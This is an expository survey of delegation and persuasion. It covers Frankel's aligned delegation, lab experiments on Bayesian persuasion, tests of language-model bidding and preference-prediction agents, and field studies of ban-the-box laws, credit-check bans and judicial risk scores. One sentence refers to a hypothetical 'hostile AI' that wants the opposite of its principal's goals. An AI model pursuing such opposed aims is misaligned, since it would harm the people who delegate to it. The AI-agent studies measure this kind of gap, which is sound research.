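A selector who knows a little about the actor's preferences can sometimes do more than limit the damage. In *Aligned Delegation*, Frankel (2011) looks for the rule that gives the selector the best result against the worst possible type of actor. In his model, the selector restricts the actor's actions instead of its information, and the actor makes many decisions of the same kind. For example, a school lets a teacher grade a class without knowing whether the teacher is too harsh, too generous or too fond of extreme grades.

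Suppose the school knows only that the teacher, like the school, wants better students to get higher grades. Frankel proves that if the teacher could have any preferences of this kind, a strict grading curve is the best rule in the worst case. The school fixes how many students get each grade, and the teacher only ranks the students. The teacher cannot change the distribution of grades, so every type of teacher does best by ranking honestly. Frankel calls this aligned delegation, because every type acts as if it shared the school's preferences.

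If the school knows more about the bias, it can allow more freedom. Suppose student i deserves a grade of θᵢ, the school loses (aᵢ − θᵢ)² when the student gets aᵢ, and the teacher loses (aᵢ − θᵢ − b)², where b is an unknown constant bias. The best rule in the worst case is then to fix the class average and let the teacher choose any grades that produce it. The teacher's total loss is

Σ (aᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2b Σ (aᵢ − θᵢ) + a constant

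The rule fixes the sum of the grades, and the teacher cannot change what the students deserve, so the second term is the same whatever grades the teacher gives. Every teacher therefore minimises the first term, which is the school's loss.

The drawback of this rule is that an unusually good class gets the same average as any other. If deserved grades vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected loss per student in a class of 25 is 0.25/25 = 0.01. An unrestricted teacher with bias b would cause a loss of b², so the rule is better whenever the bias exceeds 0.1 in either direction. With only one student, the rule would set that student's grade, and the loss would be 0.25.

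Fixing the average works badly if the teacher favours middling or extreme grades. Frankel shows that the school should fix both the average and the variance for this kind of bias. He also argues that bonuses would not help a school that knows nothing about how the teacher values money, since the teacher might ignore them or care about nothing else.

Frankel's rules protect the school against a teacher's bias of any size, but not against a teacher who, like the hostile AI, wants the exact opposite of what the school wants. Such a teacher would give the best grades to the worst students.

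## Experiments with people and with language-model agents

The theory assumes that the selector finds the best signal and that the actor updates on it using Bayes' rule. In a laboratory, researchers can set the probabilities and payoffs, calculate the theory's predictions and compare them with what people do.

### The prosecutor's problem with coloured balls

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested a version of the prosecutor and judge problem on 384 students at New York University. An urn holds one red ball and two blue balls, and one is drawn at random. The actor guesses its colour and earns $2 for a correct guess. The selector earns $2 whenever the actor guesses red. Before the draw, the selector sets the probability of each message (red, blue or blank) for each colour of ball, and the actor sees these probabilities.

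The selector's best rule is to send "red" for every red ball and for half of the blue ones. As in the prosecutor's case, a Bayesian actor is then only just willing to follow the message, and the selector wins two thirds of the rounds.

Fréchette and colleagues varied how strongly the selector was committed to the announced rule in this game and whether the selector could lie. The message followed the rule with a probability of 100, 80 or 20 per cent, and otherwise followed a choice that the selector made after seeing the ball. In half of the sessions the selector could send any message, while in the rest the selector could only name the true colour or send a blank.

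When lying is impossible and commitment is full, the best rule is to send a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue ones, which has the same effect as the best rule when lying is possible. When commitment is weak, the prediction is that a selector who can lie will say "red" after seeing any ball, making the message worthless, while one who cannot lie will reveal every red ball, so a blank shows that the ball is blue.

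Each student kept one role for 25 rounds, with a new random partner each round, and the analysis uses the last ten. The table shows how much the selectors revealed, measured by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian actor would make. A value of 0 means the messages never help such an actor, and 1 means they always reveal the colour.

| Can the selector lie? | Chance that the announced rule applies | Predicted | Observed |
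|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Yes | 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| No | 20% | 1 | 0.90 |
| No | 80% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| No | 100% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

More commitment led selectors to reveal more when they could lie and less when they could not, as the theory predicts. But raising commitment from 20 to 100 per cent produced 68 per cent of the predicted rise and only 26 per cent of the predicted fall. The theory also predicts that the ability to lie makes no difference under full commitment, but selectors who could not lie revealed much more than those who could.

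The shortfall among selectors who could lie depends partly on the measure. Suppose a selector sends "red" for 60 per cent of blue balls instead of 50. The probability of red after that message falls from 50 to 45 per cent, so a Bayesian actor always guesses blue and the correlation drops from 0.5 to 0, but the message carries nearly as much information. Fréchette and colleagues therefore also compare the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. With full commitment and lying allowed, the predicted gap is 0.25 and the observed gap was 0.30. By this measure the selectors revealed slightly more than predicted, although many did so in a way that would not change a Bayesian's guess.

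### Selectors who ignore their own commitment

The averages hide very different strategies. In the sessions with lying and 80 per cent commitment, Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the selectors' choices into four groups.

| Typical strategy | Share of choices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the predicted one | 46% | 0.51 |
| "Red" for every ball | 30% | 0.01 |
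| Mostly truthful | 9% | 0.64 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 |

Fréchette and colleagues call the second group "commitment blind". Always saying "red" makes sense for a selector who has already seen the ball and is not bound by an earlier rule, but these selectors also announced it as their rule in advance. When lying is impossible, the same mistake leads a selector to reveal every red ball, and 33 per cent of choices with 80 per cent commitment fitted this pattern. This mistake could explain why selectors revealed too little in one setting and too much in the other. An aversion to lying could not explain both results, because it would make selectors reveal more in both settings.

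The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since the experiment recorded players' strategies but not their reasons. A selector who always says "red" may simply hope that some actors will believe it. Fréchette and colleagues also fit a statistical model in which both players make errors, and it reproduces 70 to 80 per cent of the difference between the settings with full commitment. But the model's list of typical strategies comes from the same data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be.

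Simplifying the task helped a little. In the 2022 supplement to the *Econometrica* version of the study, Fréchette and colleagues report a treatment without the blank message, which is unnecessary when lying is possible. The 70 students in this treatment reached a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.34 with the blank message and 0.50 in theory.

Another 72 students played a version with an actor who was harder to persuade. A correct guess of blue still paid the actor $2, but a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents, so a Bayesian would guess red only if its probability was at least 75 per cent. The best rule now sends "red" for one blue ball in six. The gap between the two average posteriors should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Selectors adjusted in the right direction, though a sizeable minority used a rule that would have worked on the original actor but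 could not persuade a Bayesian with the new payoffs.

### How actors read the signals

In the two-message treatment, a Bayesian actor would guess red whenever red was at least 50 per cent likely. The real actors guessed red 57 per cent of the time in those cases, and 11 per cent of the time when red was less likely. They also reacted to the word itself, which a Bayesian who knew the probabilities would ignore.

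| Message | Red guesses when red was at least 50% likely | Red guesses when red was less likely |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 62% | 21% |
| "Blue" | 38% | 5% |

Some actors guessed blue even when the evidence for red was close to conclusive.

Most actors were individually more consistent than these averages suggest. Fréchette and colleagues estimated a threshold for each actor, meaning the probability of red above which that actor guesses red. For 46 per cent of actors, a single threshold explained every guess, and for 89 per cent it explained more than four fifths of guesses. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one the same method would give for a Bayesian. The others were either sceptical, demanding more evidence than they needed, or gullible, accepting less.

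A selector who faces such a mixture should not leave the actor exactly indifferent. Fréchette and colleagues calculate that, with full commitment and lying allowed, the most profitable rule against the actual actors has a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50. This rule sends "red" for about 37 per cent of blue balls, so the ball is about 57 per cent likely to be red after that message. The selector should leave the same kind of safety margin under the theory of the learning actor. Partial disclosure still earned the selector more than revealing everything or nothing, so the central prediction holds even when actors do not follow Bayes' rule.

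These results come from undergraduates playing a game with two colours and two guesses. A computer enforced the announced rule and displayed it as percentages. Outside the laboratory, actors often have to infer the rule from experience or decide whether to trust the selector, and the experiment cannot show how well they do either.

### Persuasion, payment and the appeal of the truth

A selector who cannot find the best signal could offer the agent money instead. *Incentives or Persuasion?* (Aristidou, Coricelli and Vostroknutov, 2019) compared the two methods in matched problems where a principal tries to influence an agent's choice. Principals did better with information than with payments, and agents seemed more demanding when offered money. A person who would act on favourable evidence may still turn down an equally favourable payment.

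The selectors in this experiment came close to the predicted strategies on average, but Fréchette and colleagues point out that its simple design built some features of the predicted behaviour into the task. The same caution applies to *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017), in which selectors picked from a short list of ready-made strategies. Fréchette and colleagues report that a large fraction of them chose well, given how the actors behaved. People seem to find good signals more easily when they have fewer options, but the experiments also differ in other ways, so comparing them cannot settle this.

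*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which participants playing researchers could use private information to choose a favourable sample, and evaluators then decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly.

People may also misjudge what persuades. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, asked participants to record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly expected viewers to find their true messages more believable. Despite an incentive to lie, most told the truth when their task was to persuade, while most lied when it was not. The experiment does not test the theory directly, because no one committed to a signal structure, but it suggests one reason why a selector might reveal more than would be profitable.

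### When honesty towards one's own agent pays

Someone who delegates a task to an AI agent is also a selector. The unknown state is what she wants, and the signal is what she tells the agent. Unlike the judge, who allows for the prosecutor's motives, the agent may take her description at face value. This raises the question of whether she would gain by misreporting her wishes.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, a preprint by a single author, treats the agent as a fixed rule that turns each possible report into an action. An action is within reach if some report would produce it. Two quantities then matter, both measured by the person's own utility:

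- The gain from misreporting is the expected utility of the best report minus that of the honest report.
- The *within-range regret* is the expected utility of the best action within reach minus that of the action the agent takes after an honest report.

Dube's first theorem is that the two are equal. This holds because choosing a report amounts to choosing one of the actions the agent can reach. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the agent responds to an honest report with the best of those actions.

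Within-range regret is never larger than regret measured against every possible action. An agent that did the same thing whatever it heard would have a within-range regret of zero, because no lie could improve its behaviour, but it could still be useless. Dube found that within-range regret was smaller in 58 per cent of 60,000 randomly generated games. Its average across all the games was 1.17, against 1.64 for the other measure.

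An auction illustrates the theorem. Suppose a rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, and the person values the item at 200. If the winner pays their own bid, bidding b earns (200 − b) × b/300 on average, which is highest at b = 100. An agent that bids the reported value would bid 200 after an honest report and earn nothing. The person could earn 33.3 by reporting 100, so the within-range regret is 33.3. If the winner instead pays the rival's bid, bidding 200 is best, and the person gains nothing by misreporting to the same agent.

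Agents that learn from repeated auctions can reverse this pattern. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) had already shown in *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that a person can gain by exaggerating her value to her own learning agent. Dube describes the theorem as a generalisation of their result and claims nothing more for the identity itself.

### A bidding agent with a cap

Dube tested the theorem with 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in July 2026. Dube instructed each model to maximise its client's expected surplus when bidding in the auction above, where the winner pays their own bid. Dube then applied a cap that the models did not know about. It left bids up to 40 unchanged and counted only 40 per cent of any amount above that.

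When the true value is 200 and the report is honest, a model that bids optimally offers 100, which the cap reduces to 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 64. This lowers the expected surplus from 33.3 to 136 × 64/300 = 29.0. If the report were 380, the model would offer 190, which the cap would reduce to 100, restoring the expected surplus to 33.3. The within-range regret is therefore 4.3, and the best report is 1.9 times the true value.

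Dube gave each model 25 different reports and averaged the results over five true values from 100 to 300. Seventeen models bid half the reported value every time, up to a maximum of 300. For these models, the within-range regret was 5.79, about 15 per cent of the surplus available without a cap, and the best report was on average 1.76 times the true value. Across all 25 models, within-range regret was between 2.24 and 5.79, and the best report was on average between 1.22 and 1.76 times the true value. The models with the lowest regret were smaller ones, which bid less precisely.

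The agreement between so many models is weaker evidence than it appears, because once a model bids half the reported value, the figure of 5.79 follows from the cap by arithmetic. The experiment mainly shows that most of the models can solve a textbook auction. Dube chose the cap, so the figures do not measure any restriction providers built into their models. No people took part, so the results show when exaggerating would be advantageous but not whether anyone would do it.

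The incentive to overstate the value also appeared in another type of auction. Dube repeated the test with one model from each of five providers in an auction where the winner pays the rival's bid. All five models bid the value reported to them, so reporting the true value would be best without the cap. With the cap, the best report was still 1.54 times the true value on average.

Dube also proves that, if there is a single best reachable action, any safeguard that stops an honest report from producing it must either make honesty suboptimal or make the action unreachable. For example, a strict limit of 40 on every bid makes honesty optimal for all 25 models because no report can get a higher bid through. But with optimal bids, the average surplus is 21.3 under the strict limit, compared with 31.7 for an honest client under the original cap and 37.5 with no cap.

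Letting the agent choose among permitted actions can make honesty optimal without this loss. Dube offered the same five models a menu of bids equal to a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four models chose half, so their within-range regret was zero. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose three quarters and had a regret of 9.39. The menu and the cap allowed different bids, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of letting the agent choose.

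In a further test, Dube told the five models the formula for the cap and asked them to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did this almost perfectly, with regrets of 0.00 and 0.09. The other three overcorrected, and their regrets rose to between 9.0 and 14.1. Dube calls an agent with no within-range regret "loyal" and interprets the regret as a measure of misalignment. However, the three models that overcorrected had the same instructions as the other two and got the arithmetic wrong. A person who found that she could gain by misreporting could not tell from that alone whether her agent had the wrong goal or had made a mistake.

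### Describing preferences or showing past choices

Dube's client can describe what she wants with a single number, but most preferences are harder to put into words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The harm comes from what the traveller left out of the request; the agent has no aims of its own here.

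According to Ellis and Huang, a 2025 study by Imas and others found that people differ substantially in how well they can state their preferences to an AI agent, and that these differences affect the economic results when the agent decides for them. Ellis and Huang build on this study by asking whether past choices would be a better signal than a written description.

Their participants were adults in the United States, recruited online between February and April 2026. Each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing. Later, each participant chose from 13 new pairs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these new choices, one from the participant's earlier choices and the other from the written instructions. The agents' decisions could determine the participants'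 bonuses, which gave them a reason to write carefully. Ellis and Huang excluded 6 people whose instructions contained no information and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

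The difference between 74 and 71 per cent is statistically significant but small. The choices raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over that of an agent that knew nothing, and the instructions raised it by 6. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent correctly, so Claude learned about as much from the choices as the model did.

Two choices between closely matched lotteries were informative enough to predict about as well as the written instructions. Two choices in which one lottery was clearly better raised accuracy only from 65 to 68 per cent, because nearly everyone makes those choices the same way.

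Ellis and Huang conclude that the instructions did worse because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence is the last row of the table, which shows that a text can convey nearly as much as the choices. Claude's texts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' texts, so some of the difference may reflect effort. The two agents' success rates were also closer for participants whose instructions resembled Claude's, but this is weaker evidence because the resemblance explained only about 1 per cent of the variation.

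Choices were the better signal for 46 per cent of participants and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two did equally well for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage among people whose decisions violated expected utility theory. For instance, someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Under the theory, dividing both probabilities by four should not change the preference. Participants could make up to four such reversals. Each one was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

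Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar results. The models differed when they received both kinds of information and these pointed to different lotteries. Claude then followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that this difference reflects how the companies train their models, but the experiment did not test that. A person who sends both signals cannot assume that the agent will weigh them as she would.

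The measure of success was agreement with the participant's own later choices. This measure makes sense for small gambles, where a person's choices are a reasonable guide to what she wants. It would be less suitable if she regretted her past choices and wanted the agent to do better. Ellis and Huang mention that impatience and the wish to make a good impression might make people's choices differ from their stated preferences, and leave those cases to future work.

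Participants also chose which of the two signals an agent acting for them should receive. Among those for whom one signal worked better, 56 per cent picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Yet 82 per cent chose the agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the written instructions expected them to predict better than the choices, but on average the instructions predicted worse.

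## Field evidence from hiring and courts

Lawmakers sometimes control what an employer or a judge sees before making a decision. Researchers can observe the signal and the decision, but not what the lawmakers or the decision-makers want. The utilities in this table are therefore interpretations of the cases below, based on lawmakers' stated aims and what the decision-makers probably care about.

| Selector | Actor | Signal | Likely U | Likely V |
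|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and city lawmakers | Employers | Criminal record, withheld at first | Jobs for people with records, smaller racial gap | Reliable staff, cheap hiring |
| State lawmakers | Employers | Credit report, withheld | Jobs for people with poor credit | Reliable staff, cheap hiring |
| Virginia | Sentencing judges | Risk score, added | Fewer people in prison without more crime | Safety and fair punishment |
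| Kentucky | Bail judges | Recommendation, added to a risk score | More releases with little misconduct | Little misconduct, little blame |
| Experimenters | Radiologists | AI prediction, added | Accurate diagnosis | Accurate diagnosis |

### Job applications without the question about criminal records

Many American job application forms have a box to tick for applicants with a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers from asking about convictions early in hiring. New Jersey's law, in force since March 2015, lets employers check records after the first interview. New York City's, in force since October 2015, lets them check only after a conditional offer. Supporters hope that employers will be less ready to reject someone they have met. Many also expect the laws to help Black men, since about 25 per cent of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6 per cent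 of other Americans.

Ban-the-box laws bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications, but employers still see names, which often suggest race. To test how employers respond, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws took effect, for *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. Each pair of applications had one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. They also randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction.

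The next table uses figures from Agan and Starr's 2016 draft for employers that asked about records and then removed the question.

| Share of applicants who got a callback | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law, no record | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Before the law, with a record | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Before the law, all | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| After the law, all | 15.0% | 11.0% |

The racial gap in callbacks grew from about 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points at employers that removed the question about criminal records. To account for seasonal and economic changes, Agan and Starr compared these employers with others whose forms the laws did not affect, mostly because they had never asked the question. The gap at the unaffected employers fell slightly, from 2.7 to 2.2 points, so the gap at the affected employers grew by 3.7 points relative to theirs. In the published version, *Ban the Box,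 Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, White applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 per cent more afterwards.

The comparison assumes that without the laws the gap would have changed equally at both kinds of employer. Random assignment ensures that the applicants were alike, but it cannot guarantee that this assumption holds. The estimate is similar across the draft's main analyses, but most of the p-values are between 0.04 and 0.06, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

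### What Bayes' rule predicts when a signal disappears

When a job application asks about convictions, the employer learns whether the applicant has one, and a name that suggests the applicant's race adds no information about that. If a law removes the question, a Bayesian employer starts from the share of people with records in the applicant's racial group, so race becomes relevant where it wasn't before.

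Race also changes how the employer reads other clues. Suppose 60 per cent of people with records and 20 per cent of people without have a gap in their work history. For an applicant with such a gap, the probability of a record is

- 0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 50 per cent if the group share is 25 per cent
- 0.06 × 0.6 / (0.06 × 0.6 + 0.94 × 0.2) = 16 per cent if the group share is 6 per cent.

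Agan and Starr tested whether employers relied more on such clues. After the laws, gaps in employment seemed to count against applicants by about 2.5 percentage points more than before, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. They found no clear change for applicants with a high-school equivalency certificate instead of a diploma.

The callback rates can be used to check roughly whether employers' beliefs were accurate. Suppose an employer who cannot see records averages its earlier callback rates for applicants with and without a record, weighted by the true share of each group that has one. The rate for Black applicants would be 0.75 × 12.7 + 0.25 × 8.4 = 11.6 per cent, and for White applicants 0.94 × 13.8 + 0.06 × 8.8 = 13.5 per cent. After adjusting for trends at other employers, Agan and Starr found that callbacks fell by about two points for Black applicants and rose by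 about two for White applicants, which gives rates of about 8.5 and 13.3 per cent. The rate for White applicants is close to the prediction, but the rate for Black applicants is about three points below it and about the same as the earlier rate for Black applicants with a record.

This fits the conclusion of *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* that employers probably overestimate racial differences in conviction rates, but it doesn't prove that conclusion. The shares of 25 and 6 per cent describe the population and may be different among young men who apply for entry-level jobs. Employers with few interview slots might also turn away anyone whose risk seems slightly higher, so even an accurate belief could produce a large gap in callbacks.

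Agan and Starr describe another possibility, in which some prejudiced employers reject marginal candidates who either are Black or have a criminal record. Removing the question about records would then help White applicants with records but not Black applicants, whom these employers were already rejecting.

### From callbacks to employment

Employers may call applicants back but still reject them after checking their records, so Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment. They used data from the Current Population Survey, a large household survey, for 2004 to 2014 and compared places that adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, a group that includes many people with recent convictions.

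In their 2018 version, Doleac and Hansen estimate that the laws lowered the probability of employment by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 per cent, for Black men in this group. The estimate for Hispanic men is 2.3 points, but the evidence is weaker. The fall was larger when unemployment was high and smaller where Black or Hispanic people made up more of the population, perhaps because employers with few other applicants cannot avoid a whole group. Employment rose among older Black men with little education. Doleac and Hansen regard this as evidence against simple racial dislike, since older men are less likely to have recent convictions.

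Other studies reach different conclusions. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger found that employment rose in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones, and interpreted this as a benefit to people with records. Doleac and Hansen object that the neighbourhoods' residents may have changed and that the analysis does not control for residents' characteristics. Both findings could also be true, because a law can help people with records while harming a group that includes many people without records.

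Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, rechecked Doleac and Hansen's result after correcting errors in the list of laws. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed. In the American Community Survey, another household survey, they no longer found a statistically significant effect, and the difference between the two surveys' estimates was significant. Doleac and Hansen prefer the Current Population Survey because the American Community Survey changed its employment questions in 2008, but their result is less secure than it first appeared because it depends on which survey is used.

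In *Ban-the-Box Laws*, Kaestner and Wang (2024) extended the analysis to the years when the laws spread rapidly. They found no systematic effect on the employment of men with little education, whatever their age, race or ethnicity. In a brief covering 2004 to 2019, they suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records.

Neither suggestion fits Agan and Starr's employers well. Fewer than 5 per cent of them kept the question after the laws took effect, and a record had considerably reduced an applicant's chances. A simpler explanation for the differing results is that most employers in the experiment had never asked the question on their forms. A large change at the rest could have little effect on total employment, especially if rejected applicants found work elsewhere. The evidence that employers treated applications differently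 is therefore stronger than the evidence that fewer Black men had jobs as a result.

### Bans on credit checks

Some employers use credit reports to screen applicants. According to Cortes, Glover and Tasci (2020), 11 American states had banned this for at least some jobs by November 2019, usually with exceptions for work involving large sums of money or sensitive data. Many lawmakers feared a poverty trap, in which people with bad credit cannot get a job and so cannot repair their credit.

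Bartik and Nelson (2025) estimate in *Deleting a Signal* that bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. In the working-paper version, they also estimate that involuntary separations, such as dismissals, rose by 4 percentage points among Black new hires, as one would expect if employers were choosing less accurately.

Bartik and Nelson show that the effect of removing a signal depends on how precise it is compared with the remaining signals, and not necessarily on group averages. They estimate that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants, who therefore lose more when employers cannot see credit reports, even though critics say that credit checks disadvantage minority groups with lower average credit scores.

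Suppose productivity in two groups has the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A credit report measures it with a noise variance of 1 in both groups, and an interview measures it with a noise variance of 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The employer hires anyone whose expected productivity is above 1.

| Share of applicants who get the job | Credit report and interview | Interview only |
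|---|---|---|
| Group A | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Group B | 9.0% | 1.3% |

An employer who has only a noisy interview and applies Bayes' rule will estimate each applicant to be close to the group average, so very few people in group B look good enough to hire. Whether removing the report raises or lowers the share of group B who get the job depends on how selective the employer is. If the cut-off were −1 instead of 1, removing the report would raise that share from 91.0 to 98.7 per cent, because fewer applicants would look bad enough to reject.

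Employers also looked for replacement signals. *'No More Credit Score'* (Shoag, 2016) found that job advertisements asked for more education and experience after the bans. Employment rose among residents of the areas with the lowest credit scores, but outcomes became relatively worse for Black people, people under 22 and those with medium to low scores. Whether the bans succeeded therefore depends on the true utility, U. They helped the areas with the worst credit, as lawmakers intended, but appear to have harmed a group lawmakers also hoped to help.

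These studies estimate the effect of removing a signal completely or hiding it at one stage. The theory of excluding inputs suggests that a carefully chosen partial signal could do better, but none of them tested this.

### Risk scores for judges in Virginia

Virginia judges receive an additional signal when they sentence people for felonies, a score that predicts whether the defendant will reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

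Judges followed the scores in part. In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac report that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson, in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), there were explicit instructions that the scores were supposed to lower prison populations.

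The state wanted judges to respond to evidence that a defendant was safer than expected. But posteriors must average to the prior, so a score that makes some defendants look safer must make others look more dangerous. The score therefore gives judges a reason to shorten some sentences and lengthen others, and the prison population falls only if the shorter sentences have the larger effect.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also found that judges consistently departed from the scores by being lenient towards young defendants, despite these defendants' high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. If judges were lenient for this reason, V includes culpability as well as future crime, and the judges may understand the risk well. The paper more cautiously calls the departures "suggestive of alternative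 objectives".

Judges could instead be underestimating how often young people reoffend. But the score already takes age into account, so judges had information about the risk and remained lenient, though a judge who did not trust the score might still have underestimated it. Virginia's aims are also uncertain. If the state also thinks that young people deserve lighter sentences, leniency towards them partly serves U, and a measure based only on crime and incarceration overstates the regret.

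### Recommendations to bail judges in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail judges decide whether defendants must pay to be free before trial. The state has used formulas to assess defendants' risk since 1976. According to the Minneapolis Fed article *Who decides*, the formula in force from March 2011 to July 2013 gave each defendant up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

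The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory, according to The Intercept (2020). That comparison alone does not show what caused the rise or whether it lasted. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of risk scores depend crucially on how judges use them.

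Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the effect of a recommendation on judges' bail decisions from that of the score. Before June 2011, judges saw scores without recommendations. From then on, they also received recommendations, but only for cases with scores below a cut-off. Albright compares similar cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change (design summarised in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*). Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

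The recommendation followed from the score, which judges already had, so it gave them no new information about the defendant. In the standard model, it should not have changed their decisions. Albright's explanation is that it reduced the consequences of mistakes for judges. A judge criticised for releasing someone can point to the recommendation.

Suppose a judge gains 1 from releasing a defendant who behaves and loses 4 from releasing one who doesn't. The judge releases defendants whose risk is below 20 per cent. If the recommendation halves the loss to 2, the cut-off rises to 33 per cent, and the judge also releases defendants whose risk is between these figures, although the judge's beliefs are the same. The signal has changed V itself, so a selector who predicted the judge's response using the old V would get it wrong.

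The results fit this explanation but don't rule out others. For instance, some judges may not have known how to interpret a score of 5 and may have learned from the recommendation that the state considered it safe.

### Telling a different utility from a mistaken belief

The cause of a departure matters to a selector who wants to correct it. Better training might change the decisions of a judge who misunderstands the risk, but not those of a judge who understands it and has another aim. The selector often cannot tell from decisions alone which kind of judge made them, as a simple model of bail shows.

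Let q be the judge's probability that a defendant will offend if released. Detaining someone who would have offended is worth h to the judge, and detaining someone who would not have offended loses c. The judge detains the defendant when

q / (1 − q) > c / h

The left side is the odds of an offence given the evidence. By Bayes' rule, it equals the odds before the evidence multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is for someone who would offend than for someone who would not.

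Two judges can be equally lenient towards young defendants for different reasons. The first starts with odds of offending that are half what they should be for young defendants. The second has the right odds but puts half the usual value on preventing a young person's offence, so h is halved. Both need evidence twice as strong as usual before they detain a young defendant, so they will make the same decision in every case.

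This holds for any number of states and actions. Suppose the true prior is p and the actor mistakenly believes it is p′, but reads all signals correctly. The actor behaves exactly like one with the right prior and the utility

V′(a, ω) = V(a, ω) × p′(ω) / p(ω)

No number of decisions can distinguish the two. Ilinov and colleagues similarly show that an expert's bonus can replace a difference in beliefs.

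Misjudging the strength of a signal is easier to detect. Suppose c and h are equal, so the judge detains when the odds are above 1, and the odds based on the rest of the file are 1/2. A judge who reads the score correctly detains if its strength is at least 2. A judge who underestimates every score by taking the square root of its strength needs a strength of 4. At odds of 1/4, they need strengths of 4 and 16. No fixed values of c and h would make the first judge behave like the second, because halving the odds always doubles the strength the first judge needs and quadruples the strength the second needs.

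To use this test, a researcher must know how strong the score is and how the judge interprets everything else. In real courts, judges see things that the data leave out, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Researchers also can't learn whether a defendant would have offended if the judge doesn't release them.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for addressing this second problem. They found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges may have been prejudiced, misread the evidence or had an aim other than preventing misconduct. Error is a more plausible explanation here than in sentencing because American bail law leaves little room for other aims, but a judge can still have an aim that the law does not permit.

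A change in incentives can provide better evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges' decisions before and after competitive elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Their knowledge of how to assess risk is unlikely to have changed so quickly in both directions, while the damage a bad release could do to them plainly changed. Judges may also have paid more attention during the campaign, but pretrial misconduct changed little, so any extra attention did not noticeably improve the results.

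### Radiologists with AI predictions

Radiologists have less reason than judges to want something other than an accurate answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied what professional radiologists saw when they assessed cases. Contextual information about the patient improved their performance on average, but AI predictions did not.

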